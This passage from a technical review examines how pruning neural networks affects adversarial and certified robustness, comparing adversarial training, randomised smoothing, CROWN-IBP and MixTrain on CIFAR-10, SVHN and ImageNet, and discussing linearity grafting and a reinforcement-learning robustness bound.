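| Smoothing | l2 110/255 (about l-infinity 2/255) | Votes over 10,000 noisy copies | Lower limit, with high probability |
| CROWN-IBP | l-infinity 2/255 | IBP | Lower limit |
| MixTrain | l-infinity 2/255 | Symbolic interval analysis, a linear relaxation | Lower limit |

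Each network was pre-trained for 100 epochs, then pruned and fine-tuned, with its training method's robust loss used at every stage. The next table gives the robust accuracy of the networks pruned with HYDRA. The last column is the robust accuracy at 99% pruning divided by that of the unpruned network.

| Dataset | Training | Network | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed | Share kept at 99% |
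|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | VGG-16 | 51.9% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% | 80% |
| | | WideResNet-28-4 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 83% |
| | Smoothing | VGG-16 | 61.1% | 60.7% | 59.9% | 54.4% | 89% |
| | | WideResNet-28-4 | 63.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 88% |
| | CROWN-IBP | CNN-large | 45.5% | 47.0% | 46.2% | 39.4% | 87% |
| | | CNN-small | 42.0% | 42.9% | 40.0% | 29.5% | 70% |
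| | MixTrain | CNN-large | 47.7% | 49.6% | 45.3% | 35.3% | 74% |
| | | CNN-small | 46.8% | 41.0% | 38.3% | 24.9% | 53% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | VGG-16 | 53.5% | 52.4% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 87% |
| | | WideResNet-28-4 | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.8% | 52.4% | 87% |
| | Smoothing | VGG-16 | 60.1% | 59.9% | 59.3% | 58.6% | 98% |
| | | WideResNet-28-4 | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 59.6% | 96% |
| | CROWN-IBP | CNN-large | 47.1% | 48.9% | 47.6% | 42.8% | 91% |
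| | | CNN-small | 40.8% | 40.6% | 36.7% | 19.6% | Collapsed |
| | MixTrain | CNN-large | 56.9% | 57.9% | 53.7% | 19.6% | Collapsed |
| | | CNN-small | 48.4% | 45.7% | 33.7% | 19.6% | Collapsed |

With 90% of the weights removed, every network except MixTrain's CNN-small on CIFAR-10 kept at least 94% of its robust accuracy, and seven of the 16 became slightly more robust. The methods differ clearly only when 99% of the weights are removed.

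Smoothing also preserved clean accuracy best. On CIFAR-10, removing 99% of the weights lowered VGG-16's clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.1% with smoothing and from 82.7% to 73.2% with adversarial training. CNN-large's clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 47.7% with CROWN-IBP and from 63.8% to 42.7% with MixTrain.

The ranking depends partly on the pruning rule. When Sehwag and colleagues pruned the same CIFAR-10 networks by magnitude, CROWN-IBP on CNN-large kept 76% of its robust accuracy at a pruning ratio of 99%, ahead of smoothing on VGG-16 (72%), adversarial training on VGG-16 (66%) and MixTrain on CNN-large (54%). Pruning by HYDRA's learned scores helped smoothing more than it helped CROWN-IBP, enough to put smoothing first.

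Across all networks and pruning ratios, HYDRA beat magnitude pruning in robust accuracy by an average of 8.8 points for MixTrain, 5.6 for adversarial training, 3.9 for smoothing and 2.0 for CROWN-IBP. Three cases in which the magnitude-pruned network had stopped working altogether inflate the MixTrain average, accounting for about 60% of it.

### Networks that give one answer

In nine of the 48 pruned CROWN-IBP and MixTrain networks, clean accuracy equals certified accuracy, at 10.0% on CIFAR-10 or 19.6% on SVHN. These are the scores of a classifier that gives every image the same label. In SVHN, 5,099 of the 26,032 test images (19.6%) are labelled 1.

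The share of robustness kept is therefore meaningless for a collapsed network. CNN-small trained with CROWN-IBP fell from 40.8% to 19.6% on SVHN, which would count as keeping 48% of its robustness even though its output no longer depends on the image.

CNN-small may collapse because it has too few weights left. At 99% pruning, HYDRA leaves about 2,100 weights, and it removes the same share from every layer. The last layer connects 100 neurons to ten classes with 1,000 weights, so only ten remain, or one per class on average. CNN-small still reached 29.5% on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP at this ratio, so having this few weights does not always cause a collapse.

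The number of weights left after pruning can't explain why CNN-large collapsed. On SVHN with 95% of the weights removed, MixTrain collapsed after magnitude pruning but reached 53.7% with HYDRA's mask, which keeps the same number of weights. At 99%, MixTrain collapsed with both masks while CROWN-IBP reached 42.8%.

The training itself is a likelier cause. A network that gives all ten classes the same score has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on every image, both for its actual outputs and at its bounds. If pruning leaves the bounds so loose that their loss is well above this, training can easily reduce it by shrinking the weights until the scores are nearly equal. Sehwag and colleagues did find these two methods harder to train. Their usual learning rate of 0.1 for the mask search was often too high, especially for MixTrain and CROWN-IBP, and in those cases they used 0.001.

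### Can these results rank the methods?

Two comparisons are reasonably fair. Adversarial training and smoothing used the same two networks, and smoothing kept a larger share of its unpruned performance at 99% pruning in all four cases. CROWN-IBP and MixTrain used the same networks and budget, and CROWN-IBP kept the larger share in every case where at least one of them avoided collapse. Ranking all four methods also means comparing VGG-16 with CNN-large, and the result depends on what we hold constant.

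At a pruning ratio of 99%, VGG-16 keeps about 153,000 weights and CNN-large about 25,000. A device has a limit on the number of weights, not on the pruning ratio, so it is arguably fairer to compare VGG-16 at 99% with CNN-large at 95%, which keeps 123,000. On CIFAR-10 the order then changes completely:

| Training | Network | Weights left | Share of robust accuracy kept | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
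| CROWN-IBP | CNN-large | 123,000 | 102% | 46.2% |
| MixTrain | CNN-large | 123,000 | 95% | 45.3% |
| Smoothing | VGG-16 | 153,000 | 89% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial | VGG-16 | 153,000 | 80% | 41.7% |

This comparison has the opposite bias, because CNN-large had far fewer weights to lose. The share kept is also a poor guide to choosing a network. At close to the same l-infinity budget, smoothing kept a smaller share than CROWN-IBP but certified 8 percentage points more of the images, though it needs thousands of runs per image.

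Starting from a larger network doesn't always help either. With CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, CNN-small pruned by 90% certified 42.9% of images with about 21,000 weights, while CNN-large pruned by 99% certified 39.4% with 25,000. With MixTrain, the figures were 41.0% and 35.3%. For a device with room for roughly 20,000 weights, pruning the small network would have been better than pruning the large one.

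The ranking also depends on how the loss is measured. In percentage points on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP on CNN-large lost slightly less than smoothing on VGG-16 (6.1 against 6.7), but smoothing kept a larger share of its original score. Subtracting the 10% that a network would score by always giving the same answer doesn't change the order by share kept, but it widens the gaps. Smoothing then keeps 87%, CROWN-IBP 83%, adversarial training 76% and MixTrain 67%.

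The methods' different perturbation budgets also complicate the comparison. Adversarial training had to resist changes of 8/255, and the other methods changes of about 2/255. Networks seem to lose more from sparsity when the budget is larger, as the sparse VGG4 networks trained from scratch did. Adversarial training's harder task could therefore explain some of its apparent disadvantage against smoothing.

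The scores also measure different things. Certified accuracy can drop because the network became less robust or because its bounds became looser. A drop in accuracy under PGD can understate the loss of robustness if pruning also made the gradients less useful to the attack.

For MixTrain, Sehwag and colleagues computed bounds for only one image per batch on CNN-large, compared with five on CNN-small. In their 2019 experiments, fine-tuning with such a small sample had hurt performance at extreme pruning ratios, so more sampling might have brought MixTrain closer to CROWN-IBP at 99% pruning.

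### How repeatable are the shares?

The figures for adversarial training depend on the strength of the attack, but Sehwag and colleagues found that raising the number of PGD steps to as many as 1,000 made little further difference, even for networks with 99% of their weights removed. In their tests on VGG-16 at a pruning ratio of 95%, the network kept 94% of its robust accuracy under PGD and 93% under AutoAttack.

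They don't report AutoAttack results with 99% of the weights removed, but later studies do. The table collects results at that sparsity for an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, pruned with HYDRA. The rows for Piras and colleagues come from their 2024 benchmark and 2025 paper on S2AP.

| Source | Training | Attack | Unpruned | Pruned | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | With 500,000 extra images | PGD | 51.9% | 41.7% | 80% |
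| Sehwag and colleagues | 2017 method | PGD | 44.2% | 37.9% | 86% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | PGD training | AutoAttack | 42.1% | 36.2% | 86% |
| Piras and colleagues, 2024 | No extra images | AutoAttack | 42.8% | 35.6% | 83% |
| Piras and colleagues, 2025 | TRADES | AutoAttack | 45.1% | 33.2% | 74% |

The pruning method, network, dataset and ratio are the same in every row, yet the share kept ranges from 74% to 86%. This 12-point range is wider than the 9-point gap between adversarial training and smoothing in the original experiment. Part of it is due to chance, since Piras and colleagues (2025) report a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points for the pruned accuracy, or about 3 points of the share kept. Differences in training probably account for much of the rest.

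The pruning method matters at least as much. HARP, which learns a separate pruning ratio for each layer, kept 101% of the same network's robust accuracy in the tests by Zhao and Wressnegger, 93% in the 2024 benchmark by Piras and colleagues and 92% in the S2AP tests. All three are higher than smoothing's 89% with HYDRA. Smoothing might benefit as much from unequal layer ratios, so these results don't show that adversarial training loses less. They do suggest that the original gap is due as much to HYDRA's equal layer ratios as to the training methods.

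Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) checked the CROWN-IBP results directly in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* by running Sehwag and colleagues' released code with CNN-large on SVHN. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Weights removed | Original, magnitude | Original, HYDRA | Rerun, magnitude | Rerun, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 47.1% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
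| 90% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| 95% | 47.2% | 47.6% | 45.6% | 44.2% |
| 99% | 38.2% | 42.8% | 47.5% | 44.1% |

At 99% pruning, HYDRA's share was nearly the same in the rerun (90%) as in the original paper (91%), but magnitude pruning's rose from 81% to 97%, and it beat HYDRA at all three ratios. Both methods also did at least about as well at 99% as at 95% in the rerun, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs. Li and colleagues verified the networks with CROWN-IBP bounds and the original paper used IBP, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 9-point difference in one column.

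*HYDRA* gives the certified accuracy of the CIFAR-10 CNN-large, trained with CROWN-IBP and pruned by 90%, as 47.0% in one place and 46.1% in another. It also reports most robust accuracies without error bars, so differences of one or two percentage points between methods mean little.

### ImageNet and whole filters

Adversarial training loses much more on ImageNet. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for a budget of 4/255, using a cheaper form of adversarial training that reuses each gradient calculation, and pruned it with HYDRA:

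| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 32.0% | |
| 95% | 47.1% | 21.4% | 67% |
| 99% | 31.5% | 13.0% | 41% |

The network pruned by 99% still has about 255,000 weights, more than the VGG-16 that kept 80% of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The number of weights left therefore doesn't predict the loss unless we also know how hard the task is. Under AutoAttack, HYDRA kept 35% of its robust accuracy in the tests by Zhao and Wressnegger and 31% in the S2AP tests. If the right class only has to be among the network's top five, the original network kept 51%, so pruning often lowered the right class's rank but left it in the top five.

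Magnitude pruning, the simpler rule, did no better when done gradually. With 99% of the weights pruned, Sehwag and colleagues got 9.8% robust accuracy by pruning in one step and 8.4% by pruning in 20 steps.

Only adversarial training was tested on ImageNet. Randomised smoothing also works at that scale, and testing it there would have separated the two methods more clearly than CIFAR-10 did, because pruning does so much damage on ImageNet.

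HYDRA's weakness at removing whole filters is even clearer at a pruning ratio of 90%, which leaves about 1% of the weights. An adversarially trained VGG-16 pruned this way had 18.3% clean and 16.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pruning individual weights instead, and keeping 1% of them, gave 73.2% clean and 41.7% robust accuracy. Magnitude pruning of filters did no better than HYDRA, with 17.9% and 16.4%.

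This seems to be a weakness of the method more than of structured pruning in general. In the 2024 benchmark by Piras and colleagues, the best structured method was TwinRep, which writes each weight as a product of two numbers and learns both during adversarial training. At a nominal structured pruning ratio of 90%, a VGG-16 pruned with TwinRep had 76.3% clean accuracy and 42.1% under AutoAttack. *HYDRA* has no comparable filter-pruning results for smoothing, CROWN-IBP or MixTrain, so we can't tell whether the four methods would rank in the same order.

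### Robust networks hidden inside other networks

Sehwag and colleagues also used the mask search without fine-tuning, to find out how much robustness a network's existing weights contain. In each of three VGG-16 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways, they searched for the half of the weights that did best on a chosen loss. Each accuracy below comes from a separate mask, chosen for that measure.

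| How they trained the full network | Clean accuracy | Tested at l-infinity 8/255 | Certified by smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 43.5% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial training | 94.1% | 51.4% | 63.6% |
| Smoothing | 93.7% | 48.8% | 60.7% |

Pruning alone created the robustness in the earlier 43.5% example. The search can also undo robust training. The adversarially trained network had 82.7% clean accuracy, but keeping only half of its weights raised this to 94.1%.

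The most useful result for certification is that half of an adversarially trained network, with no further change to its weights, reached 63.6% certified accuracy, against 61.1% for the full network trained for smoothing. With the attack-based smoothing loss of Salman and colleagues, the search reached 64.3%. On SVHN, a sub-network of an adversarially trained network reached 61.3%, against 60.1% for a full network trained for smoothing.

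This suggests that adversarial training may be a good first stage for smoothing. The extra epochs spent on the search can't explain the gain on their own, since the same search inside the smoothing-trained network reached only 60.7%. But pre-training with stability training may have been a weak starting point. Jeong and Shin found that other ways of training for smoothing do considerably better, and the comparison might come out differently against one of those. It also lacks a control that starts from the full adversarially trained network and trains its weights on the smoothing loss without pruning. If that also reached 64%, the mask would be unnecessary.

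The result doesn't carry over directly to certificates from bound propagation. Those also need tight bounds, which adversarial training doesn't provide.

In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) searched for robust subnetworks inside networks whose weights were still random. They tried several kinds of random weights, but mostly used weights that had the same size within each layer and differed only in sign. On CIFAR-10, a subnetwork with a fifth of a random ResNet-18's weights came within 2.1 percentage points of the robust accuracy of a fully adversarially trained ResNet-18. A subnetwork with a tenth of the weights of a larger random network reached 51.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. When they searched for whole channels instead of individual weights, they found no subnetwork with decent robustness.

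Later tests support a weaker version of this claim. In the 2024 benchmark, Piras and colleagues measured 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for such a ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed, but they had trouble reproducing the original accuracies. In 2025 they found 34.4%, compared with 49.4% for an adversarially trained network with all its weights. Random WideResNets gave similar results. A random VGG-16 reached only 11–15%, barely better than always giving the same answer, and its clean accuracy was also very low.

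Ordinary training therefore seems to contribute a lot to the 43.5% that Sehwag and colleagues found in their VGG-16, even though it doesn't make the full network robust. They measured that figure with PGD alone, and AutoAttack would probably lower it. A stronger attack wouldn't lower the certified results for the smoothed sub-networks, because their certificates don't depend on an attack.

### An experiment that would settle the ranking

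A fair test would use the same architecture for all four methods. Sehwag and colleagues couldn't do this in 2020 because CROWN-IBP and MixTrain didn't work on VGG-16. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP at 8/255 and another with smoothing at $\sigma = 0.25$. It doesn't prune them, but ResNet-18 is also a standard network for adversarial pruning, so three of the four methods now have an architecture in common. Adding MixTrain would require an implementation that supports batch normalisation.

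All four methods should use the same training images and an l-infinity budget of 2/255, with the matching l2 radius of 110.85/255 for smoothing. A second round at 8/255 would show whether the ranking changes with the budget, but smoothing would probably certify too little at that budget to be worth including. Each network should be pruned with magnitude pruning, HYDRA and HARP at the same ratios, since the pruning method can also change the ranking.

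In *HYDRA*, the pruned networks got another 20 epochs of mask search, plus fine-tuning, that the unpruned networks did not. This extra training could explain why some pruned networks improved after losing 90% of their weights. Training the unpruned networks for the same total number of epochs would separate the effect of pruning from the effect of extra training.

The comparison should test every network with both a strong attack and a strong verifier. For adversarial training, CROWN-IBP and MixTrain, these would be AutoAttack and a complete verifier with a fixed time limit. The smoothed classifier would need its usual certificate and an attack that averages gradients over the noise. If pruning lowers both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, the network has probably become less robust, but if it lowers only certified accuracy, looser bounds are the more likely cause.

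With five runs per method, a gap of 2 points would be hard to attribute to chance, whereas single runs can't reliably establish a gap of even 3. This assumes the standard deviation of 1.4 points that Piras and colleagues found for HYDRA at 99%, which gives the average of five runs a standard error of about 0.6 points and the difference between two such averages a standard error of about 0.9.

Li and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They trained the same seven-layer network at 2/255 with a one-step form of adversarial training and with CROWN-IBP, pruned both, and ran the same complete verifier on them. On CIFAR-10, pruning 97% of the weights with HYDRA reduced the adversarially trained network's tested accuracy from 68.6% to 55.4%, so it kept 81% of the original figure. But they report each network at the pruning ratio that gave it the best certified accuracy. For the CROWN-IBP network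 that ratio was 89%, and they don't give its accuracy under attack. They also verified only 200 images, so a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, before counting any variation between runs.

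## Can pruning make a network easier to certify?

Pruning can tighten a verifier's bounds, and some networks trained for certification have gained several percentage points of certified accuracy from it. But tighter bounds don't imply a more robust network. Pruning an adversarially trained network can raise its certified accuracy while lowering its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

### The half-point gain in *HYDRA*

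Sehwag and colleagues trained CNN-large on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP and pruned it at six ratios:

| Weights removed | None | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 45.5% | 46.1% | 46.0% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 46.0% | 46.1% |

They read this as a sign that pruning improves generalisation. Every pruned network beat the full one, by 0.4 to 0.6 points, but all six started from the same pre-trained network, so their results are not independent. They report no repeated runs, and the gain is smaller than the 0.9-point discrepancy between their two figures for 90% pruning.

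The pattern doesn't look like an effect of sparsity either, since removing 10% of the weights helped as much as removing 90%. The pruned networks' extra training is a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues also reran the SVHN experiment and did not reproduce the gain from pruning 90% of the weights with HYDRA. The safer conclusion is that pruning can remove 90% of CNN-large's weights without measurably reducing its certified accuracy.

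### Why removing connections can tighten the bounds

Under IBP, every connection into a neuron adds to the width of its input range, so deleting one cannot widen the range if everything earlier in the network stays the same. A narrower range is less likely to include zero, so pruning tends to leave fewer unstable neurons. This reduces the slack in a linear relaxation and the number of cases for branch-and-bound. By the worst-case formula in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), stabilising ten neurons divides the number of cases by about a thousand.

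The earlier two-neuron network shows how pruning can affect the bound and the function. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the network is robust if $y$ stays below 3.5.

| Connections removed | $y$ | True maximum | IBP limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ | 2 | 4 |
| Both from $x_2$ | $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Both from $x_1$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$ | 1 | 2 |
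| $x_2$ to the first neuron | $\mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ | 3 | 3 |

Removing both connections from $x_2$ makes the IBP limit exact. Both neurons are still unstable, but they now peak at the same input, so IBP no longer adds two values that cannot occur together. Pruning also changes the function, since at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ the original network outputs 1 and the pruned one outputs 0. If $x_2$ helps to tell some classes apart, the pruned network will be less accurate.

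Removing only the connection from $x_2$ to the first neuron makes the network easier to certify but less robust. The IBP limit falls from 4 to 3, which is enough for a proof. But the true maximum rises from 2 to 3, because that connection used to keep the first neuron's value low whenever a negative $x_2$ raised the second's.

A narrower range doesn't always make a neuron stable, either. Suppose a neuron's input is $b - a$, where $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between −0.2 and 0.2. The input is between −1.3 and −0.7, so the neuron is always off and contributes no uncertainty. Deleting the connection from $a$ narrows the range to between −0.2 and 0.2 but makes the neuron unstable. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that sparse weights do not necessarily produce stable neurons, especially in convolutional networks.

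### Pruning for stable neurons

Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty for instability to the training loss. For a neuron whose input ranges from $l$ to $u$, they measure instability as $-l \cdot u$. A range of −2 to 2 scores 4, an equally wide range of −1 to 3 scores 3, and a stable neuron scores zero or less. An earlier penalty of this kind, RS loss, is $-\tanh(1 + l \cdot u)$. It worked poorly with batch normalisation, which multiplies each channel by a learned factor $\gamma$ just before the ReLU. Training can reduce RS loss by shrinking $\gamma$, which also weakens the channel's signal. Their replacement, NRSLoss, is

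$$-\tanh\!\left(1 + \frac{l \cdot u}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

and they stop its gradient from changing $\gamma$. For a range of −1 to 1, the penalty is 0.995 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and −0.64 when $\gamma = 2$. It therefore falls mainly on unstable neurons in channels with a small $\gamma$, which they treat as less important.

They tested pruning with and without this penalty on a seven-layer network. In each of 16 rounds of unstructured pruning, they removed a fifth of the remaining convolutional weights, reset the others to their initial values and retrained the network. About 3% of the convolutional weights were left at the end. Because of the reset, the pruned networks trained for as long as the full one, so longer training can't explain their gains, though it might explain those in *HYDRA*. The networks were verified with Beta-CROWN, a branch-and-bound method, with a limit of 300 seconds per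 image.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 2/255. Each row shows the pruning round with the highest certified accuracy.

| Pruning method | CROWN-IBP training: clean / certified | Adversarial training: clean / tested / certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% / 43.0% | 82.4% / 68.6% / 1.5% |
| Magnitude | 61.0% / 50.1% | 62.2% / 55.4% / 23.5% |
| SNIP (sensitivity of the loss) | 59.8% / 48.4% | 61.5% / 55.1% / 22.5% |
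| Taylor (estimated change in the loss) | 59.9% / 47.6% | 59.7% / 55.4% / 24.0% |
| HYDRA | 60.5% / 48.3% | 60.4% / 55.4% / 23.5% |
| HYDRA with NRSLoss | 58.0% / 49.0% | 54.9% / 48.4% / 25.0% |
| Magnitude with RS loss | 58.6% / 46.3% | 60.2% / 54.2% / 23.5% |
| Magnitude with NRSLoss | 62.2% / 51.2% | 60.7% / 51.0% / 25.0% |
| Channels, by remaining magnitude | 57.5% / 44.6% | 55.6% / 48.3% / 14.0% |
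| Channels, by $\gamma$ (network slimming) | 59.2% / 47.5% | 56.9% / 49.6% / 26.0% |

With CROWN-IBP training, every pruning method tested raised both clean and certified accuracy. The gains were similar with a newer form of IBP training, where magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy from 43.5% to 53.0%, and to 54.0% with NRSLoss. The benefit was much smaller at a perturbation radius of 8/255, where magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy from 29.3% to 29.8%, and to 31.5% with NRSLoss.

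These gains are measured against a weak baseline. Kaulen and colleagues later certified 60.9% of images with well-tuned CROWN-IBP and no pruning. Pruning may have partly made up for poor training settings, and nobody has shown that it would improve the tuned network. Choosing the best of 16 rounds on the same 200 test images also favours pruning, although averaging over five training runs should limit this.

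The advantage of NRSLoss over plain magnitude pruning is even less certain. It is 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, or about two images, and the NRSLoss networks were trained without the small weight decay used for most of the others. With IBP as the verifier, the two methods scored almost the same, at 47.3% and 47.2%. Having fewer unstable neurons should produce a difference that appears only under branch-and-bound, but this difference could also be noise. RS loss made the neurons more stable than NRSLoss did but gave lower certified accuracy, so maximising stability is not the best strategy.

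With adversarial training, by contrast, magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy by 22 points but lowered clean accuracy by 20 and tested accuracy by 13. The network's true robust accuracy was between about 1.5% and 68.6% before pruning and between about 23.5% and 55.4% afterwards, so we can't tell whether it rose or fell. Verification clearly became easier, with the average time per image falling from 279 seconds, close to the limit, to 135. Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable neurons generally fell as pruning continued. They also use this to explain the lost accuracy, because a network is linear around an image if all its neurons are stable there.

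The loss in accuracy was smaller on SVHN. HYDRA raised the adversarially trained network's certified accuracy from 2.0% to 41.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.2% and tested accuracy from 89.2% to 82.7%. These results for adversarially trained networks come from single runs, but a gain of nearly 40 points is too large to be noise.

An easily verified pruned copy might also help to certify the original network. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) transfer a proof from the pruned network to the original when the certified margin is more than twice the largest possible difference between the two networks' outputs.

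### Replacing unstable neurons with straight lines

Deleting a neuron is a drastic way to remove its instability. Chen and colleagues instead use linearity grafting, which replaces the neuron's ReLU with a line $az + b$ whose slope and intercept are trainable. Ordinary neuron pruning is the special case $a = b = 0$. A line needs no relaxation, so a grafted neuron adds no relaxation error of its own.

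In the two-neuron example, replacing both ReLUs with $z/2 + 1/2$ gives $y = x_1 + 1$. Linear relaxation now gives the true maximum of 2 instead of an upper bound of 3. IBP still gives 3, because it treats the two neurons as independent even when both are linear. The grafted network also no longer depends on $x_2$, and at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ it outputs 1 where the original outputs 0.

Chen and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network and rank its neurons by how many images make them unstable and by how much they affect the network's output, measured by gradient size. They graft the unstable but unimportant neurons, then tune the network. Grafting makes certification easier but doesn't shrink the network by itself, since the connections remain.

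Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead look for the unstable neurons that contribute most to the width of the ranges in the next layer. A neuron's score is the width of its range times its largest absolute weight to the selected neurons in that layer. They work backwards from the last hidden layer, so each layer's choice depends on the neurons already selected in the next layer.

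The comparison used CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, with a complete verifier and 1,000 test images. Each cell gives clean, tested and certified accuracy. The method in the last column adds a slope loss, meant to push unstable neurons towards being always on or always off. It also encourages weights to be small and prunes 30% of them.

| Network | No grafting | Original grafting | Lipschitz-aware | With slope loss and pruning |
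|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 80.1 / 63.0 / 36.7% | 73.5 / 57.4 / 48.1% | 73.2 / 57.2 / 51.6% | 71.1 / 56.4 / 52.0% |
| ConvBig | 86.8 / 74.0 / 1.5% | 77.7 / 61.5 / 35.3% | 74.3 / 58.3 / 46.2% | 69.4 / 55.9 / 50.6% |
| ConvHuge (17M weights) | 89.6 / 74.1 / 0.2% | 78.7 / 62.2 / 9.4% | 79.6 / 62.6 / 32.3% | 68.9 / 55.8 / 51.4% |

Certification on the largest network rose from almost zero to 51.4%, and only 1.2% of its neurons remained unstable. As with pruning, clean and tested accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues had reported 32.3% certified accuracy at 8/255 for networks of this size, which is hard to reconcile with the 9.4% that Han and Kim measured for the original method at the much easier budget of 2/255.

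On ConvBig, changing the selection rule raised certified accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and switching from RS loss to the slope loss raised it by 1 to 4. But on CNN-B, grafting the neurons with the lowest scores gave 51.7%, while grafting those with the highest gave 52.0%. The score therefore seems to matter much less on some networks than Han and Kim's theory suggests. Their method also did worse than the original on MNIST, certifying 81.8% of images against 95.3% when both used their extra losses.

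Han and Kim explain the gains through the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the output can change near an image. However, their proof uses computed upper and lower bounds on the output, so it concerns how tight those bounds are, not how sensitive the network actually is. Certified training still certifies more images. On CNN-B, MTL-IBP certified 57.0% with 71.5% clean accuracy, while Lipschitz-aware grafting without the extra losses certified 51.6% with 73.2% clean accuracy.

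### A certificate against random changes

*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) reports that pruned networks can have higher "certified robustness" than unpruned ones, but it uses the term for a weaker guarantee that doesn't cover the worst case. An image passes if its prediction stays correct with probability at least 99.9% over random natural changes, such as a face smiling more or fog appearing. An image can therefore pass even if one variation in 2,000 causes an error, and an attacker would look for that variation.

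Their method, C-SAM, searches for a pruning mask that doesn't depend too heavily on any exact choice of weights. It freezes the pre-trained weights, gives each one a mask value between 0 and 1, and adds random noise to these values. One part of the loss penalises differences between the predictions from two noisy masks. Another penalises changes in the class probabilities when the image changes, relative to half the gap between the top two classes. If those two classes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the prediction is safe as long as no probability moves by 0.35 or more. A third part keeps the network's predictions similar when the mask values become zeros and ones. C-SAM then fine-tunes the network.

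A ResNet-18 trained on face images, with half its weights removed, passed on 74% of 100 test images, compared with 71% for an unpruned network trained on the same enlarged dataset, a difference within sampling error. For GoogLeNet, the pruned network passed on 49% and the unpruned one on 22%, a larger difference than sampling error would explain. But the unpruned networks were trained on the ordinary loss, without C-SAM's penalties, so the improvement may come from the penalties rather than from pruning. An unpruned, adversarially trained ResNet-18 passed on only 14% of the face images, which shows that this measure has little to do with resistance to small pixel attacks.

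### Can pruning never hurt robustness?

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove a result whose title seems to contradict much of this evidence. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy observes the state of its surroundings and chooses actions to collect reward. An attacker can alter each observation within a budget $\epsilon$. The theorem limits how much expected reward the attack can cost:

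$$\text{reward without attack} - \text{reward under attack} \;\le\; \alpha\, c\, \tilde{L}\, \epsilon$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $c$ depend on the task and the type of policy. $\tilde{L}$ is the product, over all layers, of the smaller of two measures of the size of the layer's weight matrix. One is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The other is the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum, where both sums use the weights' absolute values. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either measure, so pruning cannot increase the bound.

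The proof assumes a feedforward network whose surviving weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning can make them larger and raise the bound again, as Pedley and colleagues acknowledge. Even without fine-tuning, lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a less sensitive network. Suppose the two-neuron network sets a policy's average action. Removing the connection from $x_2$ to the first neuron lowers $\tilde{L}$ from about 2.83 to 2.45, but raises the fastest rate at which the action can change with the observation from 2 to about 2.24. Pedley and colleagues also give a sharper local bound in an appendix, and note that pruning may not lower it.

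The bound is also extremely loose at the settings in their experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward must lie between −100 and 100 times the largest possible reward for one step, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times that one-step reward. For the simulated hopping robot, the theorem's limit is about 5,900 $\tilde{L}$ times the one-step reward. This is below 200 times only when $\tilde{L}$ is below about 0.034, and a policy with so small an $\tilde{L}$ would barely react to what it observes.

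A policy can also perform badly even when the gap between the two rewards is small. If pruning lowers the reward without attack from 100 to 30 and the reward under attack from 60 to 25, the gap shrinks from 40 to 5, but the policy performs worse in both conditions. Removing every weight eliminates the gap, because the policy then ignores its observations. Pedley and colleagues address this in a second theorem, which compares the pruned policy under attack with a fixed reference policy and includes a separate term for the performance lost to pruning.

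Their experiments show both effects. Magnitude pruning raised the average normalised reward under attack by 23–26% in three simulated robot tasks, using the best pruning ratio for each. But they say robustness collapsed on a walking robot once pruning passed 50%. In a separate analysis of the worst training runs for that robot, magnitude-pruned networks averaged only 53% of the unpruned baseline's reward under attack.

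## Does a guarantee survive quantisation?

A guarantee does not automatically survive quantisation. A certificate is a proof about one exact function, and rounding a network's weights produces a different function. Keeping the guarantee requires either redoing the proof for the rounded network or extending the old proof with a limit on how far the two networks' outputs can differ.

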